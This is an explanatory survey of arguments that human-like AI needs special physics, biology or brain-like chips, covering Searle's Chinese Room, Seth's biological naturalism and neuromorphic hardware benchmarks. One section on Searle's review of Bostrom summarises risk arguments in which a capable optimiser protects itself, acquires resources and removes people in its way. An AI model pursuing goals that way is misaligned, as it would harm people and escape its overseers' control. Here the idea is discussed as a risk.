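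Penrose may still be right about the brain. Collapse may be a real process, microtubules may use it, and conscious understanding may depend on it. The machine proofs count against the inference that anything able to do mathematics must do it the way people do. If human mathematicians rely on non-computable physics, digital computers can get at least some of the same results without it.

Penrose would not call these machines intelligent. He said in 2018 that intelligence, in ordinary usage, requires understanding, and that understanding requires awareness, so he suggested the term "artificial cleverness" instead. He agreed that AI could achieve amazing things and expected it to match the cerebellum, the part of the brain that runs practised skills without conscious thought.

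Penrose's opinion of AI's dangers follows from the same view. When the moderator asked about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI might threaten human existence, Penrose said this would become a worry if people built "beyond computer devices" that used the physics he believes underlies consciousness. He thought this was far in the future and was glad of it, because such devices might feel pain and would raise ethical problems that nobody is ready to face. Present computers feel nothing, he said, so people can kick them, swear at them or throw them in the bin. That is a reason not to worry about harming computers, but computers could still harm people. A machine that found flaws in software or designed a weapon would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing.

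## John Searle and the causal powers of the brain

John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, held the view Penrose labelled B. He agreed with Penrose that running a program does not produce a mind, but he did not expect the lack of a mind to limit what the program could do. He argued that anything with a mind must have the same "causal powers" as a brain. After Searle died in September 2025, Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) presented his best-known argument as still marking the difference between AI computation and human thought.

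### The Chinese Room

Searle argued against a position he named strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example of strong AI was work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers who aren't told whether he ate it will say that he didn't, and Schank's programs could reach the same answer from stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

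In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know. He follows rules, written in English, for matching the symbols by shape alone and choosing which ones to pass out in return. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another a set of questions, and the rules a program. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. In a 1990 version, he receives a question about his favourite colour and, with no idea that the conversation is about colours, hands back symbols which mean that it is blue but that he also likes green a lot.

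The argument has three steps:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program in the room and does not understand Chinese.
3. Running the program is therefore not enough.

Searle's argument applies to any program, because a person could in principle follow any program's rules by hand. He argues that programs have only syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their shape, while understanding needs semantics, or what the symbols mean. Philosophers call the way a thought is about something "intentionality". For example, a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle claims that no program has intentionality just by being a program.

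### What a brain has and a program lacks

Brains produce understanding. Searle reasoned that if they cannot do so merely by running a program, they must do so through their physical and chemical workings. Anything else that produces understanding would then need causal powers at least equal to the brain's. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that this was a tautology and that he hoped it sounded like one.

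Under Searle's claim, something without neurons could have a mind. He allowed that Martians might think with a different chemistry, and pointed out that an aeroplane can fly without feathers as long as it can overcome gravity, as a bird does. Which materials have the right powers is a question for experiment, as is whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll.

Searle denied that copying the brain's pattern of activity would be enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man operating a network of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and shut, and correct Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. He argued that the pipes reproduce the order in which neurons fire, but not whatever it is about real neurons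 that causes understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

Searle never identified these powers or gave a test for them. The biologist John Maynard Smith, replying to Searle's 1990 letter, asked what consciousness could depend on if it depended neither on the kind of unit nor on how the units were arranged. Searle expected biologists to find out. Until they do, an engineer cannot use his claim to choose between chips. The claim does not exclude ordinary chips, since a chip has physical properties of its own besides the program it runs. Searle wrote in his 1990 letter that he had shown only that a program cannot guarantee consciousness by itself, not that "a computer can't be conscious".

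### The systems reply

One of the most common objections is that Searle should have looked for understanding in the whole system, not just in the man in the room. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. On this view, the system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their head does.

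Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He still would not understand Chinese, so the system could not either, because it would now be just a part of him. Searle added that if the right inputs and outputs were enough to prove understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand too, since we can describe digestion as a program that turns inputs into outputs.

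John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, objected to the memorising answer in a draft *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989). He compared the man to an interpreter, a common kind of program that runs other programs. An interpreter that contains nothing about chess can run a program that plays chess well. McCarthy called the man's ordinary personality Man1 and the process the man carries out by following the rules Man2. He argued that only Man2 knows Chinese, so asking Man1 whether he understands it does not show whether Man2 does.

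Searle had already rejected the idea of two subsystems in one head. The Chinese one, he said, knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He later supported this by arguing that the symbols have no meaning of their own, so someone could just as well read the conversation as a chess game or stock-market predictions. McCarthy cited codebreaking as a counterexample. Replacing each letter of an English message with another letter allows about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, or 88 bits of uncertainty about the key. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits, but in English it carries only about one, because the rest is predictable. Each letter of the coded message therefore removes about 3.7 bits of uncertainty, and after some 24 letters only one key is likely to give a sensible message. The same reasoning applies to Chinese characters, though the text has to be longer.

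McCarthy's point refutes the claim that a long text can mean anything a reader likes, but it does not show that the man or his system understands the one meaning that fits. Searle could say that a code has a solution only for a codebreaker who already understands a language. McCarthy's final reply was that nobody has better evidence that Searle knows English than that the system knows Chinese.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from imagining being the man, so the scale of his task matters. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce one fragment of text. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would take about 3,000 years. People have no experience of anything like this, so their intuitions about whether understanding could arise from it are weak evidence either way.

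### A room that has to work

The Chinese Room argument sets no limit on what a digital system can do. It depends on the system succeeding, because a room that gave bad answers couldn't test whether good answers show understanding. Searle wrote in 1980 that a system could have human capacities in some field without any intentionality. In 1990 he added that people should in principle be able to build computers that outperform humans in many kinds of activity, just as motorcycles outrun sprinters without explaining how sprinters run.

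When McCarthy drafted his letter, no program could carry on a sensible general conversation. Many ordinary products now can. This is not evidence for or against Searle, because he assumed from the start that such a machine could exist, and his claim cannot be tested by observing behaviour. People who expected digital computers to fail at language or mathematics because of the Chinese Room were relying on a claim Searle did not make.

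### From no consciousness to no danger

Searle drew one practical forecast from his position. In October 2014 he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, had argued that machines far more capable than people might destroy humanity. Searle replied that the prospect of computers rising up and killing everyone by themselves was "not a real danger". *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the main steps of his reasoning.

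Searle argued that a superintelligence would need a motive to set out to destroy people, and that nothing can have a real motive without being conscious. He held that computers are not conscious and so have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He denied that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had literally played chess, because it was not aware of playing. He accepted that a person could program robots to kill every human in sight. He also accepted that only behaviour matters when a computer flies an aeroplane or drives a car, but he thought malice has to be real to be a threat.

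Searle's premise that computers are not conscious is stronger than anything the Chinese Room supports. As he insisted in 1990, the argument shows only that a program does not guarantee consciousness. Even if no digital machine will ever feel or want anything, his conclusion does not follow, because the danger Bostrom described does not depend on malice. Bostrom takes no position on consciousness in his definition of superintelligence, and in a footnote he calls the question of "true intentionality" irrelevant to the book's concerns. MIRI notes that Searle mentioned neither passage.

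Bostrom was worried about a machine that is very good at working out which actions lead to a given result and then takes them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, explained that if a system is optimising for something that depends on only some of the quantities it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. A program that runs a factory at the lowest cost, with no instruction about the river beside it, will choose whatever level of pollution is cheapest, and it needs no malice to do so. Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because these help with almost any task.

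The mathematician Olle Häggström gave the most direct answer to Searle in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* He accepted the Chinese Room for the sake of argument and used the prefix "z-" for states that play the role of mental states in a machine without being conscious. A chess program that tunes its evaluation of positions by playing against itself might come to value having both rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to, and it would then tend to move them there. By Searle's standard this is only a z-desire, but the program moves its rooks just as it would if the desire were conscious. Häggström saw no reason why a much more capable machine could not form a z-desire to remove people who were in its way.

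Searle might have answered that unconscious machines would never become competent enough for this to matter, but he had already conceded that computers could exceed people in many activities, so he could not consistently say this. MIRI allows that matching human planning might require consciousness. If it does, a machine that plans as well as people do will be conscious and, by Searle's own standard, can have motives. If it does not, a machine could plan that well without being conscious, and its lack of consciousness would not protect anyone.

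MIRI also cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 when faulty software placed millions of unintended trades. The case shows that software can do great harm without malice, though the software was malfunctioning, not skillfully pursuing a goal. The chess example is closer to what Bostrom had in mind, but its stakes are trivial. The two examples show that Searle's reason for ruling out a dangerous superintelligence is bad, though neither proves that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

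Bill Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014) made the same objection within weeks, arguing that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle reviewed alongside Bostrom's, went further in accepting Searle's premise, writing to The New York Review of Books that digital systems cannot think or know, and that the pressing problem is what people's surroundings are enabling them to achieve. Other readers found the review reassuring. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) considered it persuasive, and Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, read it as saying that computers have no will and are dangerous only when people misuse them.

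### Nicolelis and the brain that no computer can simulate

Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist who pioneered brain-machine interfaces, did claim that there are limits to what computers can do. "The brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it," he said in a 2013 interview excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013). He called the technological Singularity, the idea that a computer superintelligence will emerge and transform the world, "a bunch of hot air". He predicted instead that humans would increasingly assimilate machines.

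In 2015 he and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel set out a theory behind the claim in a short book, *The Relativistic Brain*. They proposed that firing neurons create electromagnetic fields that vary continuously and influence the neurons. They also distinguished organisms from mechanisms, and information that a computer can process from "Gödelian" information that it cannot. According to Singularity Weblog's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel*, they offered 23 scientific predictions that others could use to try to falsify the theory. Searle offered no comparable predictions for causal powers.

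Continuous fields would not by themselves stop a computer from simulating the brain. Digital chips round their numbers, so they can only approximate a quantity that varies smoothly, but Maynard Smith had pointed out in his exchange with Searle that a computer can simulate anything that obeys physical laws, within limits of accuracy and speed. Thought seems to tolerate some error, since people go on thinking through a mild fever or after a cup of coffee, both of which disturb the brain far more than a rounding error would. Small errors might still grow, as they do in weather forecasts, and give the simulated brain different thoughts from the original, but those thoughts could be of the same quality. To show that computers cannot match the brain's abilities, Nicolelis and Cicurel need to find a process in the brain that does useful work and that no approximation can replace. Penrose looked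 for one in the collapse of quantum states, but nobody has confirmed that either.

No one has yet built a simulation that does everything a human brain does, so the claim that it is impossible is still open. Nicolelis was answering people who thought that a computer could equal the brain once scientists knew how the brain works, and he attacked the idea of copying it. The companies that built today's AI instead trained networks on text and other data. The resulting systems now prove theorems and write software, although no one has settled whether brains are computable. Much of his broader prediction has therefore already failed if "reproduce" means matching what people can do. If it means copying the brain itself, the prediction is no longer relevant to AI, which developed without such a copy.

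Nicolelis's prediction that people would assimilate machines has so far come true only loosely, since most people who use AI type or talk to it and have no implant. He has also voiced the opposite worry in an article in Noema. Because the brain adapts to what it does, he warned, people who rely too much on computers will come to resemble them, and the range of human behaviour will narrow.

### Seth's biological naturalism

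Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has developed the most detailed recent version of the view that a mind needs a particular kind of matter. He applies it to consciousness, meaning whether it feels like something to be a given system, and largely leaves out intelligence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle used "biological naturalism" for the view that consciousness is a higher-level property of brain processes. Seth's version ties consciousness to life, which need not be carbon-based.

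Searle's opponents are computational functionalists, who hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs it. In one of their best arguments, which David Chalmers developed, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes. It seems odd that consciousness should fade while the person goes on talking about it as before, so functionalists conclude that it survives in silicon.

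Seth doubts that such parts are possible. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of places. Some neurons may also fire partly to protect themselves from damaging oxygen compounds, which would make their signalling inseparable from their metabolism. In computers, by contrast, engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines. These points weaken the replacement argument when it is applied to real brains, but they do not show that the chemistry matters for consciousness as well as for keeping the cells alive.

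For that, Seth relies on a theory of what brains are for. The brain constantly predicts the signals it receives and corrects its predictions, and he thinks it does this mainly to regulate the body. Emotions, on this account, are the brain's estimates of how well the body is doing. The regulation extends down to single cells, which keep rebuilding their own material. Computers don't regulate or rebuild themselves in this way. Seth infers that experience is closely tied to staying alive, and he made the case to a wider audience in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a prize-winning essay of January 2026.

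He writes that a good enough simulation of an intelligent process can count as intelligent, because intelligence is a matter of doing, and he does not predict that AI will fail. He mentions that some biological forms of intelligence might never be possible to simulate, but his case against conscious AI does not depend on this. He also warns that systems which seem conscious but are not raise serious ethical and social problems.

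Functionalists reply that the comparison with rainstorms assumes what it is meant to prove. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* grants that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but offers a simulated calculator as a counterexample, because it really does add. Seth agrees that simulating a computation produces a real computation. The two sides therefore disagree about whether consciousness is more like addition or more like rain. A machine's performance cannot settle this, because both sides expect the same behavior from a good enough simulation.

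In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner is more sympathetic to Seth but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build some of them into a machine that isn't alive. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains, and he names chips that compute with spikes or continuous signals among the possible routes to it.

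## Neuromorphic chips

Many engineers have also argued that AI needs a different kind of computer, for reasons of speed and electricity rather than consciousness. Two projects of the 1980s were based on early versions of this argument. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel machines specialised for logical inference, which its planners hoped would converse, translate and reason. In the United States, Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine because he thought conventional computers, in which most of the memory sits idle while one processor works, were too slow for common-sense reasoning. Its first model had 65,536 very simple processors, each with its own small memory. Both projects produced working hardware. But the Japanese programme ended without the abilities its planners had hoped for, and Hillis's company filed for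 bankruptcy in 1994, as cheap mass-produced processors were overtaking specialised machines. Hillis was right that AI would benefit from thousands of simple processors working at once, which GPUs later provided.

### The memory bottleneck

In an ordinary computer, memory and processor are separate, and every number has to travel between them. This problem is called the von Neumann bottleneck, a name that *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz) traces to the computer scientist John Backus in 1978. The bottleneck is severe when simulating a brain. Versace and Chandler (2010) pointed out in *The Brain of a New Machine* that a processor must send a signal 2 to 10 centimetres to memory to update one synapse, and that a single rat neuron may have 8,000 synapses.

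Language models have the same problem. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each fills 200 gigabytes. To write one fragment of text for one user, the chips must fetch nearly all of those weights and use each one once. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes far more energy than multiplying it. GPUs use less energy per request by batching, or fetching each weight once and using it for many users' requests.

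A neuromorphic chip keeps each weight beside the circuit that uses it, as a synapse does. On most such chips, each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends a brief pulse, called a spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. Neurons that receive no spikes need almost no computation, so if one neuron in twenty fires at a given moment, the chip can skip about 95% of the additions. The saving disappears if most neurons are active.

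Some of these chips use continuous voltages, but the best known, TrueNorth and Loihi, are digital. A GPU can compute anything that they or any other digital chip can, so the claim that AI requires them amounts to saying that it would be impractical without them.

### What 20 watts buys

Arguments for neuromorphic chips usually start from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H200, a GPU for data centres, can draw 700 watts, or 35 times as much. But efficiency also depends on how much work each does.

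*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam et al., 2026) measured the energy an H200 GPU used to run a small language model with about a billion weights. When the GPU handled 16 requests at once and generated 512 tokens for each, it used 0.72 joules per token. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so someone talking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, and their 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per token. By this measure, the GPU is about eight times as efficient. When it generated only 10 tokens per request, it used 7.46 joules per token, slightly more than the brain, because the energy used to read the prompt was spread over fewer tokens.

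This comparison is unfair to the brain, which also sees, hears and controls a body while a person talks, and which is far more capable than a model of that size. Larger models use more energy per token. The brain also learns on very little energy. Running at 20 watts for 20 years, it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which 100,000 GPUs drawing a kilowatt each would use in about two minutes. So nobody has matched the brain's range of abilities on 20 watts, but AI companies aren't held to that limit and can buy as much electricity as the results are worth to them.

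Some comparisons give much larger ratios because they count the energy used to imitate neurons. IEEE Spectrum's *To build a brain* (2012) estimated that simulating a human brain with traditional digital circuits would take the output of a nuclear power plant. That estimate is relevant to general AI only if general AI requires simulating a brain.

### From Carver Mead to the cat-scale simulation

Carver Mead and his group at Caltech founded the field in the 1980s. *Digital neuromorphic technology* (Furber, 2023) explains that they started from a similarity between the equations for ions flowing in neurons and those for charge flowing through transistors at very low voltages. A few transistors could therefore reproduce by their own physics what a digital circuit would have to calculate. The group built artificial versions of the retina and cochlea, the organs that turn light and sound into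 nerve signals.

In his 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, Mead estimated that the brain was a billion times as efficient as the digital chips of the day, and ten million times as efficient as the best digital technology he could imagine. He estimated that the brain used about 10^−16 joules per operation, which put his limit for digital chips at about 10^−9 joules. Nvidia's H100 now uses less than 10^−12 joules per operation, though on numbers with fewer bits than most processors of 1990 handled. Mead was right that the brain was far more efficient than the chips of his day, but he badly underestimated how much digital chips could improve.

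In 2008 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched SyNAPSE, a programme to develop brain-like electronics "scalable to biological levels", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). Teams led by IBM, HP and HRL Laboratories competed. Versace and Chandler, who worked on HP's team, describe the goal as a machine of 10,000 chips with 10 billion artificial neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would draw one kilowatt. IT World Canada reported that the machine was also supposed to take up less than two litres.

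IBM's first famous result, announced in November 2009, ran on one of its conventional supercomputers, which had 147,000 processors and drew about a megawatt. Dharmendra Modha's team simulated about a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, which it compared with a cat's cortex. The simulation ran hundreds of times slower than a living brain and reproduced none of a cat's behavior. The work won a Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing.

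Henry Markram, who was building a more detailed simulation of rat brain tissue in Lausanne, wrote a furious letter to IBM. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) quotes his charge of "mass deception of the public" and reports his view that IBM's simulation fell short of an ant's brain. Markram objected that IBM's simulated neurons were single points that followed simple equations, without the branches and ion channels of real ones. Modha had been telling journalists that IBM's model was a "cat-SCALE simulation", not a cat brain.

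Markram was right that neuron count is a poor measure of progress towards a brain, but more biological detail might not have brought the simulation closer to intelligence either. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that nobody knew whether the level that mattered was the neuron, the synapse or the ion channel. According to the same article, the supercomputer closest to matching a person's driving in rush-hour traffic drew about 3 megawatts. Driverless taxis now cope with city traffic using computers that fit inside the car and don't simulate a brain.

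### MoNETA

Massimiliano Versace and Ben Chandler of Boston University made the clearest claim that AI needed such hardware. In December 2010, they wrote that researchers had long suspected that "real artificial intelligence can't be done on traditional hardware". Their software, MoNETA, would control an artificial animal that learned to find food, avoid danger and swim through a water maze without explicit programming. They expected to fit this general-purpose, mammal-like intelligence into a shoebox.

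The hardware was to come from HP, whose engineers had built a working memristor in 2008. A memristor is a tiny component whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it and persists without power. It can store the strength of a synapse where the signal passes. HP planned a chip with hundreds of simple cores, each attached to millions of memristors. Versace and Chandler expected it to use between a hundredth and a thousandth of the power of Nvidia's then-current "Fermi" GPUs on comparable work. They promised that within five years "powerful, brainlike systems" would run on cheap, widely available hardware.

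HP never brought the chip to market. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*, a 2026 review, still lists large variation from one memristor-type device to the next as an obstacle to commercial use. Versace and Chandler had written that a decade of rapid growth in computing power had not brought AI "the slightest bit closer", but in 2012 researchers in Toronto used two Fermi GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning.

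They allowed that a true AI could hypothetically run on conventional hardware, but wrote that it would be "fantastically inefficient", needing a massive cluster of GPUs and as much power as a Midwestern college town. They didn't foresee that anyone would pay for this, but their description was a good match for what AI companies went on to build. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, like the one that trained GPT-6 Astra, draws at least 100 megawatts.

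The five-year forecast failed, and later developments undercut the broader claim. Part of the paper's standard remains unsettled, because it called for a machine that learns throughout its life, and the weights of most deployed language models stay fixed between training runs. But the paper also said that a system without emotion and action wouldn't pass even a commonsense Turing test, and chatbots now hold ordinary conversations although nobody built emotions into them.

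### TrueNorth, Loihi and Hala Point

IBM's SyNAPSE team produced a chip, TrueNorth, in 2014. It was the size of a postage stamp, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and drew about 65 milliwatts. In IBM's demonstration, it detected people and vehicles in video at 30 frames a second. It used less power for its area than SyNAPSE's target, but had less than a hundredth of the target density of synapses. Modha's ambitions were much larger. Discover's *The Quest to Build a Silicon Brain* described his planned style of computing as "far more powerful than anything that exists today".

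TrueNorth could not learn, so programmers had to train a network on other hardware and then adapt it to the chip. *BrainFreeze*, a 2021 paper that compares large neuromorphic systems, lists the chip's synapses as storing one bit each and unable to change while running. In IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* (June 2017), Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, argued that the demonstrations used an early and inaccurate form of deep learning, and that the energy advantage vanished once accuracy was taken into account. Nvidia sells the rival product, but others also found TrueNorth hard to use. Brian Van Essen of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said in the same article that his group could run neural networks on it but that choosing and converting them was "a challenge".

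Intel's first Loihi chip followed later that year and could adjust its synapses as it ran. It had 128 cores with 1,024 neurons each on 60 square millimetres of silicon, and could process up to 37.5 billion synaptic operations a second, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). It typically drew less than a watt. In a 2020 announcement, Intel said its goal was chips that worked "less like traditional computers and more like the human brain".

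Loihi did very well on some small tasks and less well on others. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimates that checking one signal from a metal 3D printer for faults takes 17.2 microjoules on an ordinary processor, 0.82 on Loihi and 0.6 on a GPU.

Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of the newer Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel (2024) announced that Hala Point could perform 20 quadrillion operations a second on conventional neural networks, with an efficiency of up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt. According to a footnote, the test network had nine-tenths of its connections removed and received random noise as input. The machine can process only about 380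 trillion synapses a second, so the 20 quadrillion figure must include operations that it skipped. The machine is designed to skip work, but a test on noise doesn't show whether the network would still give good answers.

Hala Point is also far less efficient than the brain. The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes the Neuromorphic AI Envelope with Hala Point Supercomputer* (2024) calculated that enough of these machines to match the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons would draw 226 kilowatts, about 11,310 times as much as a brain. Artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones, so this comparison understates the gap.

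### Required, or only more efficient?

Few specialists went as far as Versace and Chandler. Elton (2016), in *Neuromorphic Chips*, reported a narrower claim by the physicist Konstantin Likharev, that these chips were the only current technology that could conceivably "mimic the mammalian cortex with practical power consumption". Likharev may have been right, but his claim was only about imitating a cortex. Elton thought the chips offered a plausible path to human-level AI within a few decades, but accepted that a design with little resemblance to the brain might also work.

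Mike Davies, who directs Intel's neuromorphic research, came closer to claiming that AI needs new hardware when he introduced Hala Point. He said the computing cost of AI was rising unsustainably and that the industry "needs fundamentally new approaches capable of scaling". The cost did keep rising, as he warned, but companies have since trained far more capable models by scaling up on GPUs and TPUs.

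Other researchers were more cautious in 2017. Steve Furber, who led the SpiNNaker neuromorphic project at the University of Manchester, told IEEE Spectrum that there was "no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application where neuromorphic outperforms the alternative". He guessed, with 80% confidence, that the technology would be ready for phones in five years. Apple put a conventional neural-network accelerator in the iPhone in 2017. Bruno Olshausen of Berkeley thought neuromorphic chips might someday produce more sophisticated AI than deep learning could, which is a weaker claim than saying general AI needs them. In *Building brain-inspired computing*, a 2019 discussion, Giacomo Indiveri of the University of Zurich recommended specialised systems for jobs such as processing sensor data, and "giving up the goal to develop general purpose computing platforms".

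For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum also asked prominent technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Nick Bostrom called the cortex's performance on 20 watts "impressive" but thought machines would soon reach rough equivalence. He thought progress in algorithms was harder to predict. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, pointed out that computing had become about ten times cheaper every five years, and expected cheap devices with a brain's raw power "soon". Ruchir Puri of IBM listed the brain's energy efficiency among the things machines might take a long time to match. None of the three named a new kind of chip as a condition for general AI.

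### Why graphics chips won

GPUs were already good at the matrix multiplication that makes up most of deep learning. Deep learning also tolerates rounding, so chip designers could use low-precision numbers and fit more arithmetic units on each chip. Neuromorphic chips gain most when activity is sparse, meaning few neurons fire at once, but the most successful networks were dense.

The spiking networks that neuromorphic chips run are also harder to train than ordinary neural networks. The standard training method, backpropagation, depends on calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the network's error. In an ordinary network, a slightly different weight gives a slightly different output, but a spiking neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change usually has no effect and gives backpropagation no basis for adjusting the weight. Researchers work around this by replacing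 the sudden threshold with a smooth slope when calculating the adjustments. But they generally do this training on GPUs, so neuromorphic chips are used only after the most computationally intensive step.

GPUs also had more users. By 2017, IBM counted more than 130 users of TrueNorth, while almost every web company and university computing department was using deep learning on conventional chips. GPU users wrote software that made the chips easier for others to use, and GPU sales paid for better ones. In 2013, *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* had already estimated that the chips for a cortex-sized system would cost about $20 million and argued that the field needed a commercial market to drive progress. The market was slow to appear, and one forecasting firm valued it at only $28 million in 2024.

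Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) shows how this can mislead researchers. It compares a spiking language model with a version of GPT-2 of about the same size. On a GPU, the spiking model generated 22.8 tokens a second and GPT-2 generated 91.5. A researcher with only a GPU would probably abandon the spiking design, even though it might do better on a chip built for spikes.

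But GPUs have also outperformed neuromorphic chips at work where the neuromorphic chips should have had the advantage. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025) cites a 2018 study by James Knight and Thomas Nowotny, who found that GPUs simulated a densely connected piece of cortex faster and with less energy than the neuromorphic systems of the time.

Conventional designers also borrowed the most useful part of the neuromorphic idea, keeping memory close to the processor. Nvidia mounts fast memory beside its data-centre GPUs. Modha's group at IBM followed TrueNorth with NorthPole, which puts memory and processing together but doesn't rely on spikes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) credits NorthPole with up to five times the energy efficiency of an H100 on image recognition. Versace and Chandler were largely right in predicting that chips would combine memory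 and processing.

### The current case for neuromorphic hardware

The best argument for these chips today is that electricity limits what AI companies can build and what a battery-powered device can do. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Nearly all its weights are negative, zero or positive versions of a single value, so the chip can add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying. The table gives their results for sequences of 16,000 tokens and a single user. The transformers are similar in size to the adapted model, and the Jetson is a small, low-power GPU system.

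| Model and chip | Writing, tokens per second | Writing, joules per token | Reading, tokens per second | Reading, joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.405 | 6,632 | 0.0037 |
| Same design on an H100 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 84,600 | 0.0009 |
| Transformer on an H100 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 60,500 | 0.0038 |
| Transformer on a Jetson | 12.8 | 1.2 | 1,440 | 0.0115 |

Loihi 2 generated text faster and with much less energy than any of the others. A model generates one token at a time, so a single user leaves most of an H100 idle. The model can process many tokens of a prompt at once, and on that task the H100 was 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 on the same design and used a quarter of the energy. Data centres also keep their GPUs busy during generation by serving many users at once. The H200 that Vellaisamy and colleagues tested used 0.72 joules per token on a model about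 three times as large. That is less energy for the model's size than Loihi 2 used, but the set-ups differ and the Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary version.

Loihi 2's strengths matter more for a robot or a hearing aid, which has only one user and a small battery. *All On-Board* (2026) describes a Loihi 2 chip that learned to balance a pole on a simulated moving cart, with both the learning and the simulation running on the chip. It used less than a thousandth of the energy an ordinary processor needed to reach the same success in training. The task is a beginner's exercise, but TrueNorth could not learn on the chip at all. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) reports a spiking design that classifies emotions from brain waves in 18 microseconds and uses 97.5% less energy than standard models.

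Neuromorphic chips are also good at simulating nervous systems. In 2009 Chandler said that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet made even a synthetic nematode. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports simulating that worm's nervous system up to 1,211 times as fast as standard neuroscience software on a Jetson, using less than 0.05% of the energy. The advantage grew with the size of the network, although the worm has only 302 neurons. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reports a similar result from Peking University, where a chip that stores data and computes in the same array modelled brain structures up to 478 times as fast as Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020.

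The most promising result for language models comes from a hybrid design that uses spikes for only part of its work. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) ran such a model on an FPGA, a digital chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The FPGA generated 643 tokens a second at 0.044 joules each, while an Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU running the same model generated 407 tokens a second at 0.403 joules each. Part of the energy saving comes from simpler arithmetic, since the FPGA used whole numbers and the GPU used 32-bit decimals. The GPU could also have saved energy by using shorter numbers.

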